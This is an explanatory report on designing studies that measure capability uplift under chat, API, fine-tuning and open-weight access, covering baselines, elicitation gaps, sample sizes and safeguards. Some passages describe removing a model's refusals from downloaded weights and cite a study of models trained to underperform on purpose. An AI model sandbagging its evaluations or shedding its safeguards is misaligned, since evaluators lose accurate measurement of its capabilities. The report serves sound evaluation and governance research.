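# Measuring capability uplift under chat, fine-tuning and open-weight access to AI models

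## Three ways to reach a model, and what uplift means

Companies offer large AI models to the public in several forms. A person can type questions into a chat window. A customer with a more specialised need can sometimes train a private copy of the model further on the company's servers. Some companies also let anyone download the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, call each of these an access style. Uplift is how much better people, or automated systems, do a task with a model than without it. Researchers measure uplift under different access styles to learn whether the style changes what people can do. They mostly study dangerous tasks, because a company can shut down a chat service but cannot recall weights that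 other people have copied.

### One model in three forms

Inkling is a convenient case because its developer offers all three kinds of access. Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released the model on July 15, 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the full weights are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and users can fine-tune Inkling on Tinker, the company's training service. Techzine reported that Tinker's web console also has a chat page, the Inkling Playground.

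In a chat interface, a user writes a prompt, reads the answer and tries again with different wording. The user can change the prompt but not the model. The company runs the servers, so it can filter prompts and answers, log them and close accounts.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The user supplies the examples, and the service adjusts a copy of the model to fit them. With Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning API, the user writes Python code and the service schedules the work and allocates processors, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places such services between prompting and downloading the weights. According to the company, they allow more serious misuse than prompting alone, but the provider can still monitor usage, maintain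 guardrails and revoke access.

A user who downloads the model's weights can run it offline, train it by any method, edit the weights directly and remove its refusals of harmful requests, all without anyone else knowing. The obstacle is hardware. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) puts the memory requirement for the full-precision Inkling model at 2 terabytes, or sixteen of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors. A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. The compressed version of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, needs 180 gigabytes and runs on two H200s.

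Secure fine-tuning, in the strict sense, means training a copy of a model on the provider's servers, under the provider's checks, without receiving the weights. Inkling is a slightly awkward example because those checks work only while the weights stay private, and someone whom Tinker turns away can download Inkling and train it elsewhere.

A fourth style, between chat and fine-tuning, is a sampling API (application programming interface), which lets a user's own program send the prompts. The model is the same and the user still cannot train it, but a program can send thousands of prompts, keep the best of many answers and connect the model to other software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as a separate level of access, above a hosted app and below fine-tuning. The four styles differ as follows.

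| | Chat | Sampling API | Secure fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | By hand, in the provider's interface | By program, within the provider's limits | By program, with the tuned copy | As much as the hardware allows |
| Tools | Those the provider builds in | Any the user connects | Any the user connects; training can teach their use | Any |
| Further training | No | No | Yes, with the methods the provider exposes | Yes, with any method |
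| Direct change of the weights | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who can monitor | Provider | Provider | Provider, including the training data | Nobody, if the user runs it locally |
| Who can withdraw access | Provider | Provider | Provider | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| Skill | Writing a question | Basic programming | Programming and preparing training data | Running and training large models |
| Hardware | Any device with a browser | Ordinary computer | Ordinary computer | For the Inkling family at the precisions above, one to sixteen data-centre processors, owned or rented |

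### The terms

*Uplift* is measured against a baseline, which is whatever people would use without the model. If a group with internet search answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, and a similar group with search and a model answers 35, the uplift over search is 15 questions. Researchers can also report it as a ratio. If the baseline were instead an older model, and the group using it also answered 35 correctly, there would be no uplift. Many trials recruit *novices*, people without expert training in the task's field, and each study sets its own definition of a novice.

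*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. According to its model card on Hugging Face, Inkling scored 29.7% without tools and 46.0% with them on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. The card does not establish that both scores cover the same questions, so the gain of 16 points is approximate. Elicitation can also reverse the ranking of two models. On the same card, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored slightly below Inkling without tools (29.4%) but above it with them (50.2%). A *scaffold* is the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and repeated steps.

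The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score a tester gets from a model and the best score the model could reach, which nobody observes directly. A tester who ran Inkling without tools would have missed at least those 16 points or so, and a more skilled tester might find more. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

*Safeguards* are measures that limit the answers a model will deliver: refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users. For example, a filter might block a request for help with a weapon before it reaches the model. Refusal training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too, although they can train it away. Filters and monitoring run on the provider's servers and are not included in the download. Inkling's card therefore advises downstream developers to add their own filtering and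 monitoring, but a malicious user will ignore this advice.

A *helpful-only model* is a version of a model trained or configured not to refuse requests, so that testers can measure its abilities without refusals hiding them. Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines made helpful-only versions of both and tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The company reported that these versions gave no new uplift and were comparable to existing open-weight models.

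In *malicious fine-tuning*, a developer goes further and trains its own model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, to estimate the worst case before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such testing as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Thinking Machines describes its variants as optimised to comply with harmful requests, but does not mention training them to be better at the tasks. Its test is therefore a good check on the capabilities that refusals were hiding, but a weaker check on those a determined user could add through training.

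*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling on this ground, arguing that models at least as capable in the dangerous domains were already available for download. The measure is reasonable for a single decision, but its baseline rises as more capable models are released. Once one capable model is public, the next of similar strength adds little marginal risk, regardless of the total risk.

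### Where the question comes from

Much of the thinking behind these distinctions comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). At the time, debate about releasing AI systems was mostly about which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, and that a developer can let people use it for certain purposes without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. He gave OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. Approved users reached it through a web page or an API, and OpenAI allowed some proposed uses, banned others and judged the rest case by case.

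Shevlane divided the developer's controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop a user from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. Use controls depend on this second kind, since a rule built into a model does not last long if the user can retrain the model. Withholding some of the information is a poor substitute. Shevlane's example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online had full use of the model, while the rest could not generate any text.

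Shevlane favoured models that run in the cloud, where the developer can monitor use, give different people different levels of access and withdraw capabilities that turn out to be harmful. He also expected fine-tuning "at arm's length", with the developer vetting each proposed change. His argument is about control, and he did not measure how much a user's ability changes from one arrangement to another.

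Kembery and Reed asked for that measurement. They complained that AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities, acknowledged that risk depends on access but gave no procedure for deciding who gets which kind. They proposed that each company publish a "Responsible Access Policy", with tests of each access style, an assessment of each class of user, and advance commitments on when to grant or revoke access. They also wrote that researchers should explore how particular capabilities change between a chat interface, secure fine-tuning and open weights, giving priority to chemical and biological work, cybersecurity and autonomous replication (a model copying and running itself), and wanted to know which access styles make safeguards easier to bypass.

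Kembery and Reed drew up an *access assessment matrix* to make the resulting decisions easier to understand. Its four columns are the access styles: chat interface, sampling API, fine-tuning API and downloadable weights. Its four rows are groups of users: governments and AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the general public. Each cell gets one of three verdicts: strong evidence that giving this group this kind of access would be safe and highly beneficial, a need for further research, or evidence suggesting that the risks outweigh the benefits. The published cells hold hypothetical values, so the matrix shows how to record findings but doesn't report any.

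The grid has separate rows for different groups because the same access helps some people more than others. Groups differ in their goals, time, money and skill at eliciting abilities from a model. A fine-tuning service might add nothing for someone without suitable training data but a great deal for a laboratory that has it. The columns, at least those on the right-hand side, are less independent than they appear in the grid. A company can give auditors a fine-tuning account and deny one to the public. If it gives auditors the weights, a single leak would make them public too, and changing the verdict later would not undo that.

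Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, judged that, with a few notable exceptions, empirical evidence on the risks and benefits of different access styles was "generally lacking". They proposed that within six months, evaluators should compare access styles on harmful-task benchmarks, on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and on the gains from improvements made after training. Within a year, evaluators should compare expert prompters with ordinary users, and low-skill actors with sophisticated ones. Studies of longer-term trends would follow, to support irreversible decisions such as releasing weights.

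### Why "more open" is not one scale

Uplift may not rise steadily as access moves from closed to open. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), mapped categories of risk against a gradient of access. Most risks, including malicious use, rose with access, while the risk of reinforcing social bias fluctuated. The mapping rests on working groups, interviews and a survey of experts, so it records informed opinion about how risk changes with access. Kembery and colleagues warned that talk of a spectrum can mislead because it implies that usefulness grows in proportion to access and that what holds in one domain holds in others, both of which may be false.

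Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which is whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use it. They calculated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. Users of a closed model with a good chat page had no such expense, and the page let people with little technical skill use the model, including malicious people. So the more closed form of release may well give a novice more usable capability.

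Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, that the danger of misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. That seems right about who can do the most with such a model, but the barrier is lower than the purchase price of the hardware suggests. Hugging Face rents out a ready-made installation of the compressed Inkling-Small for $22 an hour. For limited hardware, there is a compressed version of the full Inkling that is 86% smaller but keeps only about 74% of the original's accuracy on the measure Hugging Face reports. The capability of a downloaded model therefore depends on which version is used.

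Secure fine-tuning varies just as much from one service to the next. Tinker accepts the user's own data, training loops and loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors during training). *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) found that OpenAI's service offered much less control. Users could set only a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs the size of each training step, and the documentation did not explain in any detail how the training worked. A result from one service may therefore not hold on the other.

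The biggest confounder is probably the choice of model. Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison, says its Inkling model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Inkling's model card lists its score on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam as 29.7%, compared with 53.3% for Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic. Open-weight models also differ widely from one another. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the ten most downloaded to argue that their capabilities and risks vary too much for a single "open-weight" category. A researcher who compares Claude Fable 5 in a chat window with a fine-tuned Inkling that has a scaffold has changed the model, safeguards, tools and training at once, and cannot tell from the two scores which of these changes caused the difference.

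## How to design a fair comparison between access styles

A fair comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the access. Existing lists of access levels cannot serve as a test plan because they tend to illustrate each level with a different model. For example, the table in *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates API access with Anthropic's Claude 4, API fine-tuning with OpenAI's GPT-5, and open weights with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1.

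### Uplift and the access contrast

Let Y(a, g, d) be the mean outcome when user group g attempts task d with access style a. The outcome might be a success rate or a grade. Let Y(b, g, d) be the mean outcome for the same kind of people on the same task under the baseline b. Uplift is the difference between the two:

U(a, g, d) = Y(a, g, d) − Y(b, g, d)

The access contrast between two styles, say open weights (w) and chat (c), is the difference between their uplifts:

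C(w, c) = U(w, g, d) − U(c, g, d)

If both uplifts use the same baseline, the baseline cancels and the access contrast is Y(w, g, d) − Y(c, g, d). Researchers who disagree about what the control group should have been allowed to use can therefore still agree on the access contrast.

The ratio between two uplifts depends on the baseline success rate, but the difference between them does not. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time with chat and 40% with open weights. If the baseline is 5%, the uplifts are 5 and 35 points, a ratio of 7. If the baseline is 9%, they are 1 and 31 points, a ratio of 31. The difference is 30 points in both cases. A ratio of the success rates themselves (40 to 10, or 4) doesn't depend on the baseline, but it hides how many more attempts succeed. Going from 1% to 3% triples the success rate and adds 20 successes per thousand attempts, while going from 40% to 60% multiplies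 the rate by only 1.5 and adds 200. Ratios are still useful when a task is much easier in the trial than in real life and there is reason to think that access multiplies the chance of success. If a study reports the success rate of every group, readers can calculate both the differences and the ratios.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies an improvement, although a measured effect can be zero or negative. The difference between two access styles can also be negative, and it applies only to the group and task studied. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. One warned that a study must pick a particular route to a harmful outcome, and that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

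### Choosing the baseline

The baseline cancels out when two forms of access are compared, but it still helps determine whether either is worth worrying about. A 30-point difference between them has different implications if people already reach 5% with a search engine than if they already reach 60% with a model anyone can download.

Many trials compare a group that has only a search engine, called the internet-only baseline, with a group that also has the model. This comparison tests what the model adds, but it is becoming harder to keep AI out of the baseline. Search engines now include AI answers, and web pages contain AI-written text, so the control group gets some help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists this problem, along with participants using a commercial chatbot after hours. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues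 that they had considered restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an "amnesty" at the end in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty.

When people in the control group use AI, the measured uplift shrinks, but the difference between the access groups stays the same. Leakage between the access groups does change that difference. If the true success rates are 10% with chat and 40% with open weights, and a fifth of the chat group secretly downloads the open model, the chat group will score 16% and the difference will fall from 30 points to 24.

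A second kind of baseline is an existing model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) suggests measuring the marginal risk of an open release against both the status quo and a more restricted release, such as an API. If the open and restricted releases use the same model, comparing them is a comparison of access styles. The paper warns against assuming that the closed release is safer, because the result depends on how well the API's safeguards work. OpenAI compared its open-weight gpt-oss with existing open and closed models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), but Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still do not make comparisons with other models systematically.

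*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. The choice can decide the result. If five models in a row each raise the success rate by 4 points, the fifth adds 4 points over its predecessor and 20 over the pre-AI baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this gradual increase the "boiling frog" effect and warns that it could erode safety standards. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it regards the choice of baseline as an open question. An uplift study doesn't need to settle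 that question, because it can report its result against both a fixed baseline and the best model available on a stated date.

### Splitting a gap into its causes

The numbers in this example are invented. Novices attempt a task that the provider's safeguards are meant to block, and every group uses the same model. With safeguarded chat, 10% succeed. After someone has removed the model's refusals, 40% succeed. Adding tools raises the figure to 50%, and fine-tuning on relevant examples raises it to 55%.

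There is a 45-point gap between safeguarded chat and the model with refusals removed, tools added and fine-tuning applied. When the changes are made in that order, removing refusals accounts for 30 points, tools for 10 and fine-tuning for 5. Two thirds of the gap comes from the model no longer refusing, but a reader who saw only the total might conclude that open weights make people far more capable.

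The split depends on the order of the steps, however, as the combinations that the sequence skipped can show. Suppose that tools alone, with the refusals still in place, raise success only from 10% to 12%, because the model usually refuses before it uses a tool. Suppose also that fine-tuning weakens the refusals, so that fine-tuning alone gives 30%, fine-tuning plus tools gives 36%, and fine-tuning plus removal of the remaining refusals gives 48%. The same 45 points then divide in six ways, one for each order of the three steps.

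| Order of the steps | Removing refusals | Adding tools | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, tools, fine-tuning | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Refusals, fine-tuning, tools | 30 | 7 | 8 |
| Tools, refusals, fine-tuning | 38 | 2 | 5 |
| Tools, fine-tuning, refusals | 19 | 2 | 24 |
| Fine-tuning, refusals, tools | 18 | 7 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning, tools, refusals | 19 | 6 | 20 |
| Average of the six orders | 25.7 | 5.7 | 13.7 |

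The averages in the last row are Shapley values, a standard method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A company making a decision usually needs one particular row instead. If it offers safeguarded chat and is considering a fine-tuning service, the relevant figure is the 20 points that fine-tuning adds to the safeguarded model. Fine-tuning adds 5 points for a user who already has the weights, a model without refusals and a set of tools.

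Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, ran into the same problem with real systems. The study tested biology assistants in which a request could meet two layers of safeguards. The model's provider might refuse first, and a separate filter downstream could act only on what the provider let through. Write P = 1 if the provider intervenes and D = 1 if the filter does, with 0 otherwise. The final outcome is then

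I = P + (1 − P)D

so the filter gets no credit for a request that the provider has already refused. Mahato measured how much more often a system intervened on dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) than on matched harmless ones. Two configurations passed the main test. In both, the provider's refusals alone accounted for a difference of 55.3 percentage points, while the filters changed it by −4.3 and 0.0. A count of final refusals would have made the two filters look effective. Mahato describes the split as accounting over observed actions, not a causal estimate, and the same caution applies to the table above.

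### The best result and the average result

For a fixed model, the best achievable result cannot get worse as a user gains permissions, because the user can still use every method that was available before. Someone with the weights can leave them unaltered and type in the same questions that a chat user would, so the best result with the weights is at least as good as the best result with chat.

This holds only if the user with the weights can do everything the chat user can. A hosted product may include a search tool or other software that is not part of the download. A user who can afford to run only a compressed copy has, in effect, a different model. The argument is also about the best *achievable* result, which a tester may not reach. Open weights give a tester many more things to try, so a tester with one week may well fall further short of the best result with the weights than with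 chat.

Giving users open weights instead of chat can lower their average success rate. In another invented example, the task is harmless and no safeguard blocks it. A hundred novices with only a search engine succeed 10% of the time. A similar hundred with a hosted chat product that has search and coding tools built in succeed 30% of the time. A third hundred get the weights instead. Twenty of them manage to run the model with tools and succeed 60% of the time. The other eighty give up and go back to the search engine, where they succeed 10% of the time. The third group's average is therefore 20%. The uplift is 10 points for open weights and 20 points for chat, so the access contrast is −10 points, even though the people who got the weights to work had the highest success rate in the trial.

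Researchers can analyse the third group in two ways. The first counts everyone who received the weights, whether or not they used them, and gives the 10 points. The second estimates the effect on those who used them by dividing the 10 points by the 20% who did, which gives 50 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the first as the main analysis and the second as a check. That seems right for a question about the general public. For a determined and well-funded group, the second figure is a better estimate, although the twenty who ran the model were probably more skilled to begin with, so the other eighty might have gained less than 50 points even with help.

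The example also overlooks that people can often use an open-weight model without handling its files. Solaiman and colleagues compared the usability of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3, with that of two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four had a chat interface, an API and some means of fine-tuning, and third parties also ran chat interfaces for the two open models. A trial should therefore specify whether its open-weight group gets only the files or may also use services that other companies build on them. Allowing those services is closer to what happens after a release.

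### The full experiment

The ideal study is a *factorial* experiment, which tests every combination of the factors. It would use one model and vary the access style, the user group and the effort budget, meaning the time and money each person may spend. There would be four access conditions: safeguarded chat, secure fine-tuning, open weights and a control group without the model. With two user groups (novices and specialists) and two effort budgets (one day and one month), there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Researchers can assign access and effort at random but not expertise, so they would recruit novices and specialists separately and randomise within each group.

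The factorial study would provide measurements for the cells of Kembery and Reed's access matrix. It would also add effort as a factor, which could change the results. For example, fine-tuning might be useless to someone with a day but valuable to someone with a month. When the effect of one factor depends on another in this way, it is called an *interaction*.

Sixteen cells would still not separate the effects of refusals, tools and training, because a person who moves from chat to open weights gains freedom on all three at once. Separating them requires the eight combinations from the worked example, and testing all eight with people would be very expensive. It might be more realistic to test the eight combinations with automated agents, whose runs are cheap to repeat, and recruit people for the few comparisons where their skill and persistence matter most.

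Keeping a hosted model fixed is difficult. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed, while planning a study, that "the same exact model" had begun to refuse more often and that the earlier version was no longer available. In an ordinary trial, an update might do limited damage because it reaches all participants at once and affects them equally. In a comparison of access styles, however, the hosted model could change during the study while the downloaded copy stayed the same, and the researchers would mistake the update for an effect of access. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep one version unchanged for the length of the study.

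The standard advice in the *Principles and Guidelines* is to give all groups the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the control group, so that researchers don't mistake a better design for a better model. But a polished chat page is part of what a hosted service offers. Using the same page for everyone isolates the effect of what each group is permitted to do with the model, while giving each group the product as it exists measures what people would get in practice. Both experiments are legitimate, and they could give opposite answers.

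Participants also vary in how well they use AI. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning about the tools. Researchers can address this by measuring AI skill before assigning participants to groups, then balancing the groups on it. Expectations can also bias the results, since people know whether they have a chatbot and may try harder if they do. Comparing two access styles probably involves less of this bias than comparing against a group with no AI, because everyone has a model. Outside the trial, people may combine access styles, for example by using a strong hosted model with a weaker open one.

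### How many people it takes

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance, called 80% *power*, of finding the difference if it exists. The usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.3, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 people per arm and 580 in all.

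Testing for an interaction requires a larger sample. To find out whether the gain from open weights is 10 points larger for specialists than for novices, researchers must subtract one difference from another. That involves four cells, each with its own random error, so the variance is about double that of a simple difference. Each cell then needs about twice as many people, roughly 580, for a total of 2,320. With twice as many people per cell and twice as many cells, the total is about four times the sample needed for a main effect, which matches the rule in the *Principles and Guidelines*. If the interaction is only half as large, the required sample quadruples again.

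The same guidelines recommend a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new causal claims, because early studies in a field set precedents. The right-hand column below uses 2.81 instead of 1.96.

| What the study should detect, with 80% power | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% against 30%, two arms | 290 per arm, 580 in all | 490 per arm, 990 in all |
| Interaction of 10 points, four cells | 580 per cell, 2,320 in all | 990 per cell, 3,940 in all |
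| Interaction of 5 points, four cells | 2,320 per cell, 9,290 in all | 3,940 per cell, 15,760 in all |

At 580 people per cell, the sixteen-cell study would need about 9,300 participants, half of them specialists. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial of 110 people in two equal arms has about a 23% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise, it would need to be from 20% to about 44%.

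All these figures assume that each participant's result is independent of the others, but members of a team influence each other, and so do students in the same class. Researchers can correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of the cluster and ρ is the correlation between its members' results. For teams of five with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so 290 people per arm become about 410. If participants are likely to share tips within a class of 25, the researchers should assign whole classes to each arm, which at the same correlation requires nearly 1,000 people per arm. It is also a mistake to count ten tasks done by one person as ten independent results.

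A study can use fewer participants by grading their work on a scale, which gives more information than pass or fail, or by testing their ability beforehand, which removes some of the noise. It can also use participants as their own comparison. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this with one group in a three-group trial at Amazon, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. That group worked first without the model and then with it. When comparing access styles, this works in only one order at best, because participants cannot unlearn what they learned from the first model.

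*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on an attempt to develop a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concludes that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". It argues that regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go choice that depends on a single answer, and that they would learn more from a close description of how AI changes what people do. This is a fair point for laboratory work, where recruiting 580 participants may not be feasible. It is less convincing for the release of weights, which is an irreversible go/no-go choice. When a small study finds no significant difference, readers can easily mistake that for evidence that there is none. The report should at least state what size of effect the study could have detected, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends.

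### What to settle before the data arrive

A study with several access styles, user groups and outcomes offers many comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. *Preregistration* limits this problem. The researchers publish their hypotheses, one main outcome and an analysis plan before they collect data, and they report any departure from the plan. A strict plan can also leave part of a study unfinished. Mahato had committed in advance to a replication using a model from a different provider, but the model became unavailable before data collection and the protocol did not allow a substitute, so the replication remained incomplete.

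Graders should not know which group produced the work. The *Principles and Guidelines* advise researchers to strip identifying data, shuffle the order and check that graders agree with one another. Gupta and colleagues hid the condition from their expert graders and brought in another expert when two scores differed by three or more points on an eleven-point scale. Blinding may be imperfect when comparing access styles, because a fine-tuned model can have a recognisable way of writing.

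The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Gupta and colleagues required a difference to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and to be at least 10% of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that means 10 points, the same as the rise from 20% to 30% in the calculation above. But if the true difference is exactly 10 points, the measured difference will fall below 10 by chance about half the time, however many people the study recruits. A developer that wants to reliably detect a true difference of 10 points has to set its threshold lower.

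To claim that two access styles are practically equivalent, researchers have to decide how small a difference is harmless. If they choose a margin of 5 points, they have to show that the whole confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, lies between −5 and +5. If the interval runs from −4 to +14 points, the difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes differences that would worry most people.

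### Whether anyone has run the full comparison

There appears to be no published study that compares the same model under chat, secure fine-tuning and open weights. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found none, but they were not exhaustive and may have missed one. Such a study may also exist privately. Three of the 16 studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

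A suitable model now exists, since Thinking Machines offers Inkling in all three forms. But getting a large enough sample is a serious obstacle, and so is getting a provider to freeze its hosted version and let outsiders test it with the safeguards on and off. Each available study varies only one or two parts of access, such as refusals or further training, and the studies usually differ in their models, tasks and participants. Adding their results together to estimate the missing comparison would require assuming that the order of the steps makes no difference, which is false even in the invented example.

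## Experiments on how much prompting and fine-tuning draw out of a model

A comparison between two access styles depends on how well the tester uses each of them. Let E(a) be the best score a model could reach with access style a, M(a) the score the tester gets, and G(a) = E(a) − M(a) the elicitation gap. For open weights (w) and chat (c), the measured difference is

M(w) − M(c) = [E(w) − E(c)] − [G(w) − G(c)]

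The measured difference between two access styles equals the true difference only if the tester falls short of the best possible score by the same amount in both. Suppose the best scores are 30% with chat and 60% with the weights. A tester skilled at prompting gets 26% from chat, but runs out of time while setting up the training and gets only 28% from the weights. The measured difference is then 2 points instead of 30. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the best score is 60% with either style, a tester who types one question per task into the chat window but spends a month building tools for the downloaded model might get 35% from chat and 58% from the weights.

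AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research estimating that elicitation improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. Some elicitation methods work in any chat window, some require a program that sends the prompts, and some require permission to train the model.

### Prompts, worked examples, tools and scaffolds

The easiest way to draw more out of a model is to reword the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who writes like an expert may therefore overestimate what a novice would get from the same chat interface.

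Another option is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved problems in the prompt. It needs no special access, but it can fail where training succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues trained one model to perform below its ability on multiple-choice questions, even when the prompt contained a correctly answered example. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples recovered most of that ability.

Tools can also raise scores, as they did for Inkling on Humanity's Last Exam. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models had a command line and Python for software and mathematics tasks but no tools for Humanity's Last Exam, so they probably scored lower on that exam than they would have with tools.

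The scaffold determines what text the model receives at each step and when a run ends. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and action. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. It also ended a run after three or more equivalent answers in a row. Without the summaries, a long run would have hit the text limit, and a larger budget would have helped less.

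A scaffold's effect on a model's score is harder to measure. McFadyen and colleagues tested only one scaffold, which they list as a limitation. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI and the security company Irregular could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But newer models made better use of large inference budgets than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold cannot explain the whole gain.

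### More attempts and more tokens

McFadyen and colleagues ran five benchmarks on six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the scaffold returned whether each answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, a partial score). In the other half, it returned only an acknowledgement. The table shows average gains across the models, in percentage points unless noted.

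| Benchmark | Gain from repeated answers within a run | One long run against ten short ones, same total budget | Gain from a larger token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.3 | 41.7% → 60.6% | 11.9 (64,000 → 5 million) |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 14.2 | 50.1% → 78.4% | 0.3 on its own scale (16,000 → 10 million) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 14.4 | 67.3% → 70.1% | 0.3 (16 million → 30 million) |
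| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10.4 | 65.7% → 72.0% | 1.3 (7.3 million → 10 million) |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 6.4 | 62.5% → 65.3% | 11.7 (1 million → 10 million) |

The two large gains in the last column (11.9 ± 10.4 and 11.7 ± 11.0 points) are uncertain, and the FrontierMath set had only twelve problems. The small gains partly reflect a high starting point. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

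The gains from repeated attempts depend on someone being able to recognise a correct answer, because a task counted as solved if any of the answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether it was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

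An attacker can often check code by running it, but checking advice about a biological experiment may take weeks in a laboratory. Repeated attempts are therefore likely to help more in cybersecurity than in biology, and to help experts more than novices. A novice using a model may score lower than the model does alone.

AISI's cyber tests show how much a small budget can miss. In its joint study with Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget B:

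success rate ≈ α + β log₂ B

Each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of points, β. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a twentyfold increase. If the pattern held, gaining the same number of points again would take 1 billion tokens. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so one determined user could afford many runs. An evaluator's expense comes from repeating every task several times.

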